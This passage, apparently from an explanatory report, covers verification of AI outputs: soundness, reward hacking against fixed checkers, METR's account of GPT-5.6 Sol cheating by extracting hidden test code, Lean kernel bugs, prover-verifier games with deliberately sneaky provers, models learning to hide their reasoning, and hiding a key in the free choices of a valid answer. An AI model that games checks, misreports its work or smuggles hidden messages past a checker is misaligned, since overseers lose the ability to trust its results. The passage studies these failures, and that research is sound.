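A proof system with a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸ can withstand far more attempts. Suppose a dishonest prover makes 2⁴⁰ attempts, about a trillion, and the checker tosses new coins each time. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁷.

The tiny error is only part of the reason. The 1% in the earlier example is an average over many wrong answers. A test suite that uses no randomness gives the same verdict on a program every time, so a prover that has found a wrong program it accepts can be certain of passing. The 2⁻¹²⁸ applies to every wrong answer separately, because the chance comes from coins that the prover hasn't seen. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) define an interactive proof so that only the checker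 has access to the random values, which means the prover cannot predict the checker's messages.

In the earlier example of counting the settings that make "x₁ or x₂" true, a dishonest prover can succeed if it learns the checker's random choices in advance. It claimed that there were 4 such settings when there are 3, so it had to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 modulo 101. If it knows that the checker will pick r = 5, it can send 57X + 24. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. The value at 5 is 6 modulo 101, which is the correct value there. From then on the prover has only true claims to defend, so the checker accepts the false count with certainty.

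Many working systems replace the checker's coins with a hash of the prover's messages, so the prover can send a proof without interacting with the checker. A prover can then privately test as many messages as its computing power allows, which is one reason designers want such small errors. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several mistakes in published systems. One description left certain values out of the hash, and the resulting vulnerability affected multiple implementations. Another paper understated the cheating probability. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues also provide a machine-checked proof of soundness for the sumcheck protocol, the method in the counting example.

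### Training against a fixed checker

Unlike independent attempts, training benefits from earlier rejections. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, the checker marks each one, and the training algorithm makes accepted answers more likely in future. The checker usually stays fixed, though some researchers train it as well.

Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of a model's wrong answers contain it. If the model's attempts are independent, it will produce about 100 wrong answers, on average, for each one the checker accepts. But if each round of training doubles the odds that a wrong answer contains the phrase, the same checker will accept more than half of the wrong answers after 7 rounds and more than 99% after 14.

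Random errors are much less harmful. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses them with a number J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In this theory, a model learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets steadily worse if J is negative. The checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones has J = 0.94, so random errors at those rates should slow learning only slightly.

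To test checker errors that a model can learn to trigger, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker was exact, except that in some runs it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that final accuracy was 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

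The difference lies in what the model learned along with the word. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and mostly went on to do the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a computer program and made up the output, giving −33.054 for a sum that comes to 79.637. Egashira and colleagues capture this with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger t,

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A\*(y),

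where the sum runs over the set Sₜ of answers y that contain t, and A\*(y) measures how far y scores above the average answer to the same problem under an exact checker. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if C(t) was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) tended to die out before they did any damage.

So a lower error rate before training does not guarantee a better result. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, and within about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly everything. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range, so that the checker accepted only answers on one side of the true one, it made fewer errors at the start but the trained models were worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar result for 64 problems, each with one wrong answer that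 the checker accepted. The model exploited a wrong answer more when more problems shared it, even though the error rate stayed the same. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors produced models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

Researchers planted the errors in these experiments, but models also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that readily gave high scores to outputs with openings that sound like reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". The failure can also be gradual. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked models training on medical questions, with a weak judge deciding which criteria each answer met. At first, about 39% of the newly credited criteria were undeserved, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training.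 Performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it kept improving when models trained with a stronger judge.

In most such experiments, nobody can measure the true score exactly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where they could, and trained models against deliberately weakened versions of the exact checker. With one weakened checker, the training score rose to 0.940 while the true score on 96 held-out cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the model had learned to pad its answers.

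*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports evidence on the other side, from an experiment with programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. Such errors persisted in all three families of models, but training didn't amplify them, and in one family they declined. Performance on held-out problems stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance. Even so, nearly half of the reward that came from the extra leniency went to programs with real bugs. Gupta and Joshi explain results like this by arguing that an error does serious damage only if the model can find a way to trigger it and do so repeatedly. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

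The search therefore matters because training against a test suite can make it a less reliable check. The same suite might be adequate for a program from a model that hadn't trained on those tests, but nearly worthless for one from a model that had trained against them for thousands of steps.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

A model can also get around a checker while working on a single task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In a June report, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how the evaluators treated cheating.

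METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but too few long tasks remain, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it considers 270 hours far beyond what its tasks can measure.

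The evaluators had to know how the model got its results before they could decide which to count. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well they detected cheating. Any cheating they missed would make it too high, but counting the tasks where they caught cheating as failures makes it too low if the model could have solved some of them honestly. To judge whether the model was dangerous, METR relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

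### Multiple testing and preregistration

Statisticians face the same problem when researchers run many tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers often call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, at least one of the twenty useless drugs will probably appear to work.

Suppose the most successful of the twenty drugs has a p-value of 0.04. If the researcher had tested only that drug, and it was useless, a result this good would happen only 4% of the time. But if the researcher tested all twenty and all are useless, the smallest p-value will be 0.04 or less about 56% of the time, even though the data on the most successful drug are the same in both cases.

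The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Twenty tests, each with a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, together have at most a 5% chance of producing any false positive. By the same calculation, keeping a fallible checker's total chance of a false acceptance at 1% over 500 wrong attempts means it must accept no more than 0.002% of wrong answers. This works only if each attempt's chance of fooling the checker stays below a known limit. When a model trains against the checker, that chance rises as the model learns, so dividing by the number of attempts no longer gives a valid bound.

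A correction also requires an honest count of the tests. Preregistration helps because researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, so readers can tell a planned test from one chosen afterwards. An AI developer could do something similar by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by publishing the failures, as Sutherland asked OpenAI to do with its mathematics problems. Neither would require anyone to understand how the model reasons. If the attempts are independent, it may be enough to know how many there were and how often the system solves problems of that kind.

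### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disputed whether it matters if a theory came before or after the data it fits. A scientist who devises the theory before seeing the observations has predicted them, while one who already knew them and built the theory to fit has accommodated them. Many people feel that prediction is better evidence.

John Maynard Keynes disagreed, calling the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). On this view, how strongly data support a theory depends only on the logical relation between them, which is the same whether the theory or the data came first. The date of a theory's discovery is a fact about the scientist, and it has no more bearing on the theory than the contestant's memory has on whether 83 × 97 is 8051.

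In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Peter Lipton defended giving extra weight to a theory's successful predictions. A scientist who already knows the data has a motive to fudge the theory by adding complications until it fits. Nobody can fudge a theory to fit results they don't yet know. A perfect reader could detect fudging from the theory alone, but scientists are not perfect readers, even of their own theories, so how a theory came about is indirect evidence of its quality.

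Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave this idea a statistical form in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). Overfitting means fitting a theory to the noise in the data as well as to the underlying pattern. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements, errors included, but it will often predict the eleventh badly. A straight line that passes near all ten is more likely to predict it well. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. It may be just as good as prediction if the reader knows that the scientist used a method that properly penalises extra coefficients. When the reader knows only that the theory fits, successful prediction is evidence that the scientist didn't overfit.

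The disagreement with Keynes is therefore smaller than it first appears. Suppose a program passes ten tests that its programmer had already seen. The program might be a table of the ten expected answers. Someone who can read the code will see the table and doesn't need to ask about the programmer, but someone who can only run the ten tests should care a great deal about whether the programmer had seen them. Keynes's view applies well to a sound certificate, where the checker examines the relation that matters. A fallible checker gives only a sign that the relation holds, and the reliability of that sign depends partly on how the system searched. A large neural network is closer to the program that nobody can read, so it is worth knowing whether its training included the test questions.

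### Errors in proof checkers

Lean's kernel is meant to reject every invalid proof, but like any program, it can have bugs. In 2026 people found several, some with help from AI. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, true or false, but it did not affect the procedure Lean recommends for possibly dishonest proofs.

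The next one did affect that procedure. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour of his report.

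Errors have also appeared outside the kernel. In September the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the fault was in a text-handling function and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The firm came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

The usual reply is to recheck the proof with other kernels. A kernel is small compared with the rest of a proof assistant, so different people can write their own in different programming languages. A talk by Lean (2026) lists the reference kernel in C++, two in Rust called nanoda and nanobruijn, and lean4lean, written in Lean. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

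This is good protection against accidents. If an honest mistake has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping through each of two kernels, and their bugs are unrelated, it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of slipping through both. The protection is weaker against somebody looking for bugs, because the difficulty of finding one in each kernel adds up instead of multiplying. Kumar's disproof was an example. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that nanoda had accepted it too. Nanoda didn't share the Lean bug, according to Lean's notes on the July fix, but it had an unrelated one, since repaired, and the disproof exploited both.

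So how a proof was found still matters somewhat, even when the proof is formally checked. A mathematician is very unlikely to find by accident a proof that depends on bugs in two kernels. A model trained for a long time with acceptance by Lean as its reward might find one, even if nobody intended it. Proofs from such a model are worth checking with several up-to-date kernels, including ones that its training didn't use.

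Another defence is to prove the checker correct. McConnell and colleagues recommend this for certifying algorithms, because a checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks and can often be written in a slower language that is easier to reason about. But that proof also needs a checker, and Machine Logic notes that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs.

Adams argues in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that large formal proofs need independent audits. An auditor can rerun the proof with different software and look for problems that no kernel is meant to catch, such as a correct proof of the wrong statement. A formal proof is a file that anybody can keep, so when someone finds a bug in a kernel, users can run their old proofs through the repaired version without repeating the search or finding out how it went.

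## Training language models to give answers that can be checked

Language models usually justify their answers in ordinary language, which no proof kernel can check. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to write solutions that a weaker model or a person can check. Training against a fixed checker often teaches a model to exploit the checker's mistakes, so the main method, the prover-verifier game, keeps retraining the checker on the prover's attempts to fool it. ("Verifier" is the usual word for the checker in this field.)

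### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes/no questions. A weak but trusted network, the checker, is trained to answer correctly. A stronger network, the prover, sends it a message and is trained to make it answer "yes", whatever the right answer is. The prover's goal therefore matches the checker's when the right answer is "yes" and conflicts with it when the right answer is "no".

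Each network trains to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it did. If the checker says "yes" with probability p, the prover's loss is −log p, whichever answer is right. The checker's loss is the same if "yes" is right, but −log(1 − p) if "no" is right. At p = 0.9, the prover's loss is about 0.11, while the checker's is about 0.11 if "yes" is right and 2.30 if "no" is right.

In one experiment, the networks had to find a small plus sign of a particular colour in a grid of red and blue squares. The checker could process only part of the image. Without being told what to send, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus as a certificate, and the checker learned to look there. If there was no such plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the checker rejected it. Anil and colleagues then froze the checker and kept improving the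 prover's messages, but they almost never got a false "yes". The same attack always fooled a checker that had trained with a purely cooperative prover.

The outcome depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. If the checker sees the question first, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" when the answer is "yes", and it never learns to check anything. If the prover commits first, the checker can learn to infer the correct answer from any message that depends on that answer, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages that carry no information.

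The game works when the checker commits to a strategy before anyone reveals the question, knowing that the prover will choose its best reply. Anil and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game, where neither player gains by changing its strategy, always gives a complete and sound checker. If both players choose at once, there is also a bad equilibrium in which the checker ignores the prover, because neither can start a useful protocol alone. In practice, Anil and colleagues train the networks in turns because the checker-first version takes a lot of computation. They warn that a system that has not reached equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

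### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapts the game to school mathematics, where the answer is a number instead of "yes" or "no". It splits the prover's job into two roles. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the checker, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. One language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. The checker reads a solution and gives it a score v between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.

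The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on this score and on q, which is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. The theory requires two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂, so a solution that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that suit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

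The checker does best by giving 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every incorrect one.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the checker commits first, then at equilibrium the helpful prover is always correct, and the checker gives the helpful prover's solutions a score of 1 and every incorrect solution a score of 0. If some incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it, and the checker would lose. A checker without any such weakness loses nothing, so a checker that accounts for the prover's reply will have none.

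This argument assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and so finds every weakness. A real network can represent only some of these functions, and training finds only some of the weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They show only that a limited set of attacks gets harder.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written working is meaningful, because "correct" refers only to the final answer. A checker that ignored the working and solved each problem itself would satisfy the theorem, and the prover could then write nonsense above the right answer. Training gives the prover an incentive to write useful working only if the checker is too weak to solve the problems without it.

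### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, the checker first trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the initial model and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against that checker. Both started the next round from their original weights, so only the checker's training data changed between rounds.

The reward that worked best departed from the theory. The prover writes several solutions to a problem, and the checker gives each a score, which in practice can be any number. The training program subtracts the average score from each to get a relative score. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its relative score if it suits the prover's role, which means being correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one. Otherwise it earns minus that score. Suppose four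 solutions score 3, 2, 0 and −1, so their relative scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the second is correct. The helpful prover earns −2, 1, −1 and −1, and the sneaky prover would earn 2, −1, −1 and −1. A reward closer to the theory did worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the checker learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

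For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The researchers asked contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. In the main study, 75 people saw solutions in random order and made 15,983 judgements. They did well on solutions from the starting model, but became slower and less accurate on those from the model trained for correctness.

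After several rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. The accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be easy to check is called the legibility tax.

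Training worked when the checker was much smaller than the prover, having used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power in its initial training. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. When the checker was as large as the prover, the prover's answers became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover of the same size can more easily imitate the checker's mistakes. Another possible explanation is that such a checker could solve the problems itself, so the prover gained nothing by showing clear working.

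The checkers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them in three ways. After the initial round, none of these attacks beat a checker a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A checker a thousandth of the prover's size was vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

The mistakes that did get through became subtler. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need 2.875 gallons, buy three and pay $75 each. A sneaky solution gave 1150/400 as 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each pays $100. Every other step follows, so a reader who checks only the structure of the argument would miss the error.

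Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training progressed. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot study, in which ten judges had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Practice would have helped the judges in later rounds, but fatigue would have lowered their accuracy, as subtler mistakes would. The same pilot produced the human results for the largest checker and for a version of the game without roles. The main study avoided the ordering problem but didn't test sneaky solutions. It also left out problems where a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which were about a third of the problems in each round.

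The method needs problems with known answers, because both players' rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. But people would most like help checking solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows yet. The method helps there only if a model that learned to write clearly about school mathematics also writes clearly about harder subjects. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

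They say a reader verifies a legible solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and they do not claim that the solution describes the prover's thinking. They also say correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. They share the complexity theorist's view that how an answer was found is irrelevant, but they apply it to checkers with no soundness guarantee.

### A separate translator

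Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write clear solutions, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a "solver" only to get right answers, then froze its weights. A "translator" reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution for the checker. A second, "sneaky" translator also receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and both translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, and the checker started from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Training used 16,000 school mathematics problems, half for the checker and half for the other models,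 and ran for eight rounds.

Kim and Lee changed the definition of completeness so that the prover can sometimes be wrong, as long as the checker accepts its solution whenever the answer is right. The translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and argue for it as convincingly as possible. They prove that at equilibrium the translator always keeps the answer, and the checker accepts its correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. Like the earlier theorem, this result assumes an ideal equilibrium.

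On 1,024 test problems, the original model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. The translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy, and their final answers matched the solver's on 99.8% of the problems. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, where one model both solves and explains, got 22.3% right.

The 56.9% accuracy follows almost directly from the 99.8% agreement, because two sets of answers that differ on 0.2% of problems can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The translator's prompt also includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Training to convince the checker could still have pulled the translator towards other answers. It didn't, but this is a weak test because the translator only had to copy a number.

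It is less clear whether the new solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not run a human study, but they report that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first.

One of their published samples gives some reason for doubt. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver computed 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator's version still gave the 42 and the 126, but left out the addition and went straight to "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and ended with "Answer: 126 books". The two solutions therefore have essentially the same working, and a reader needs the missing addition to tell them apart, though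 a checker that can add 42 and 126 by itself does not. A single sample doesn't show how common this is, but it is what one would expect from a reward that depends on the checker's verdict and not on whether the steps are complete.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also imperfect. In Kim and Lee's version, the prover had to write its readable solution without reasoning privately first, which they say could be another main cause of the tax. Letting the ordinary prover write private notes before its solution would test this. If its accuracy then got close to 57%, the lack of notes would explain most of the gap, and a separate translator might be unnecessary. Kim and Lee also used different models from Kirchner and colleagues, changed the reward, and stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round, after the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one. The 22.3% is therefore a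 weak estimate of how much accuracy the original method loses.

### Keeping the answer and changing the route

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. A clearer name for this is answer preservation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "faithful" in the stronger sense of matching how the model reached its answer.

A translator can preserve every answer and still misdescribe how the solver found it. Suppose the solver got 168 by multiplying 42 by 4, or by remembering the problem from its training data. A translator that wrote "42 + 126 = 168" would still preserve the answer. The translator's prompt instructs it to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the training program never tests whether it does. If the checker gave the addition a higher score than the multiplication, the translator would get a higher reward for writing the addition.

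A translator must sometimes depart from what the solver wrote to produce a valid solution, because a correct answer can come with invalid working. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems where a program can check each step. All the solutions in the main training set were valid. On problems of lengths seen in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid working. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid working.

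More than half of these invalid solutions contained no arithmetic mistake and failed because a step used the wrong quantities. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A model that needs the number of glands could use the number of manatees instead and still get the right total. If a translator corrected this, the reader would get a better proof but lose the evidence that the solver had confused two quantities. That evidence would matter to someone deciding whether to use the solver on a problem where the numbers differ, though not to someone who only wanted this answer.

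Copying the solver's working word for word would not solve the problem either, because that text may be a poor record of the computation, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1. In another of their experiments, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on lightly scrambled solutions. It was about as accurate as the model trained on clean ones, although none of its written working passed the check. They point out that the model may still have done useful reasoning internally. Still, the result means that a text can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it.

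### Pressure on the solver's reasoning

Accuracy is one reason to use a separate translator. Another is that a model rewarded in training for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide whatever looks bad. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes earlier research in which models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to conceal their thinking and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct pressure on these two models' chains of thought. It advised developers to filter, moderate or summarise the chains before showing them to users.

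Kim and Lee's arrangement protects the solver's reasoning in the same way, because the solver finishes training before the translator starts. Anyone can still check the solver's reasoning for signs of a hidden objective. This protection would disappear if developers trained the two models together, or kept choosing solvers whose reasoning was easy to translate.

Leaving the reasoning alone also has a drawback, because the most accurate models don't necessarily produce the reasoning that is most useful to weaker ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening parts of about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could then finish the problem correctly. The larger of OpenAI's two models was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh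 for usefulness to weaker models. Across all 12 models, accuracy and usefulness were weakly negatively correlated (−0.39).

This doesn't establish that accurate models are generally hard to follow. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate after OpenAI's two models, and they ranked first and third for usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models without training any to be legible, so the tradeoff may partly reflect a lack of effort to make them legible. They also didn't test human readers. In mathematics, a weak model asked to flag incorrect solutions raised fewer false alarms on reasoning from higher-ranked models. On graduate science questions, this relationship disappeared after they controlled for text length, probably because the weak models didn't know the relevant facts, and clear writing is of limited help to a reader who can't tell whether the stated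 facts are true.

Users of the leading closed models see only summaries of the models' reasoning, which is why Roytburg and colleagues left those models out of their study. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the hidden reasoning of six models with the reasoning the same models wrote in their visible answers. The two differed consistently in features such as talking to oneself and backtracking. For some models, one or two such features were enough to tell the texts apart more than 90% of the time, and the gap was larger on harder problems.

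Separating the solving from the translation gives the reader a cleaner text, but makes that text useless as evidence about the solver. This is reasonable if the reader can check the text properly. Developers should keep the solver's original working for anyone who also wants to know how the solver works. People may mistake the translation for an account of the solver's reasoning, especially if its makers call it faithful.

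The translator adds a risk for readers who can't check the text properly, because it has to argue for the solver's answers even when they are wrong, as they are on 43% of the test problems. In the theoretical game, it gets a higher reward for making a more convincing case for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that both translators are trying to trick the checker when the answer is wrong.

The reward in their experiments is different, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem. When the solver is wrong, a translation that is more convincing than average loses points in proportion to its score, while one that is less convincing than average loses a flat 2 points. Each problem has four translations, and their scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so no score can exceed √3, or about 1.73. A translation just above average therefore loses the least, and even the most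 convincing one loses less than any below average. A human study would need to measure how often people accept these wrong answers, and whether they would have accepted the solver's original version less often.

### Checking by dialogue

Some researchers have used the structure of the game without training the models to play it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one unmodified language model, the prover, defends an answer while another questions it. The questioner sees the answer, the claims behind it and a paragraph of reasoning, but not the prover's internal reasoning. The paper claims no formal soundness for this method, since the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and the questioner may miss the flaw.

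*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports how often a checker accepted wrong answers from two kinds of dishonest prover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, questioned it for up to 12 rounds without knowing about these instructions. Haiku accepted the wrong answer on 12 questions (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to maintain a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference of six could easily be due to chance. Neither prover had been trained against Haiku, so a prover given the kind of training Kirchner and colleagues used might succeed far more often.

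A dishonest prover can also do harm by getting a good answer rejected, which soundness does not prevent. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses an idealised game in which one model searches for evidence and another either answers from it or abstains. A sneaky searcher supplies evidence that is sufficient but so hard to use that the second model wrongly abstains.

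## Choice among several valid answers, and answers withheld

A sound checker rejects wrong answers, but the prover still decides whether to give an answer and which valid one to give. The argument from complexity theory relies on the assumption that neither decision can harm the user. This assumption is safe for many uses, but it fails when valid answers differ in ways the user cares about, or when the user takes a refusal as a sign that no answer exists.

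### Counting the free bits

If k answers pass the check, the prover's choice among them can carry up to log₂ k bits that the check does not constrain. A contestant who must list the two prime factors of 8051 in increasing order can only write "83, 97", so k = 1 and the answer carries no such bits. If the judge accepts either order, k = 2, and the contestant could use the order to send an accomplice one bit.

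Other problems allow far more valid answers. A three-colouring of a graph gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Suppose the graph includes 100 vertices with no edges. Each can take any colour, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ ways to colour them, enough to encode about 158 bits. The prover can hide a 128-bit encryption key there by writing it in base 3, which takes 81 digits, and colouring 81 of the vertices red for 0, green for 1 and blue for 2, and the checker will accept the colouring whatever the key is.

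A question with only one correct answer can still have many valid certificates, and the choice among them can carry information. The greatest common divisor of 21 and 30 is 3, but the multipliers that prove it could be 3 and −2, −7 and 5, 13 and −9, or any of infinitely many other pairs. A program that checks the multipliers and then deletes them passes on only the number 3. Likewise, someone who only needs to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true has no reason to open a 17-million-line Lean proof.

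Free bits also let a prover choose among valid answers. Twenty free bits give about a million valid answers, so the prover can probably find one with a property that only one in a million of them has.

### When the choice matters

The number of bits is a poor measure of the harm. Suppose the vertices are exams, the colours are three time slots, and an edge joins two exams if some student takes both. The 100 unconnected exams can go in any slot without a clash. If nobody minds which slot they get, the 158 bits are harmless. But if one slot is late on a Friday, a program could give it to every exam from one department. Even a single bit can do harm if it decides which of two people works on Christmas Day.

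Sometimes the user can scramble the choice. Rolling a die to recolour the 100 unconnected vertices destroys any message in their colours, and the colouring stays valid. To do this, the user must know how to turn one valid answer into another at random, which is easy for unconnected vertices but not for, say, a computer program.

In cryptography, someone who chooses among several valid answers can hide a weakness in the one they pick. Many systems rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and the remainder of gˣ after division by a large prime p. The users of such a system have to agree on p, and anyone can check that a proposed p is prime and meets the recommended conditions. Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, built a 1,024-bit prime that passes these checks. It looks random, and p − 1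 has a 160-bit prime factor, as recommended. But they chose it so that an unusually fast method would work on it, and they computed a discrete logarithm for this prime in a little over two months on an academic cluster.

They believe that detecting the trapdoor from the prime alone is infeasible. They found no trapdoored prime in wide use, but they acknowledge that this is what one would expect if trapdoors are hard to detect. Two primes can pass the same tests even though only one is safe, and the difference lies in how somebody found them.

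Standards bodies have tried to deal with this by making part of the search public. Several standards recommend elliptic curves (equations that many encryption systems use) whose coefficients are hashes of a published seed, and many of them call these curves "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team objects that checking such a curve verifies only the hash computation, so the curve would pass even if its designer had picked the seed without any randomness. To show how much freedom designers still have, the team generated about 250 curves of this kind. A designer who knew of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million could try about a million seeds and publish one that produced a weak curve.

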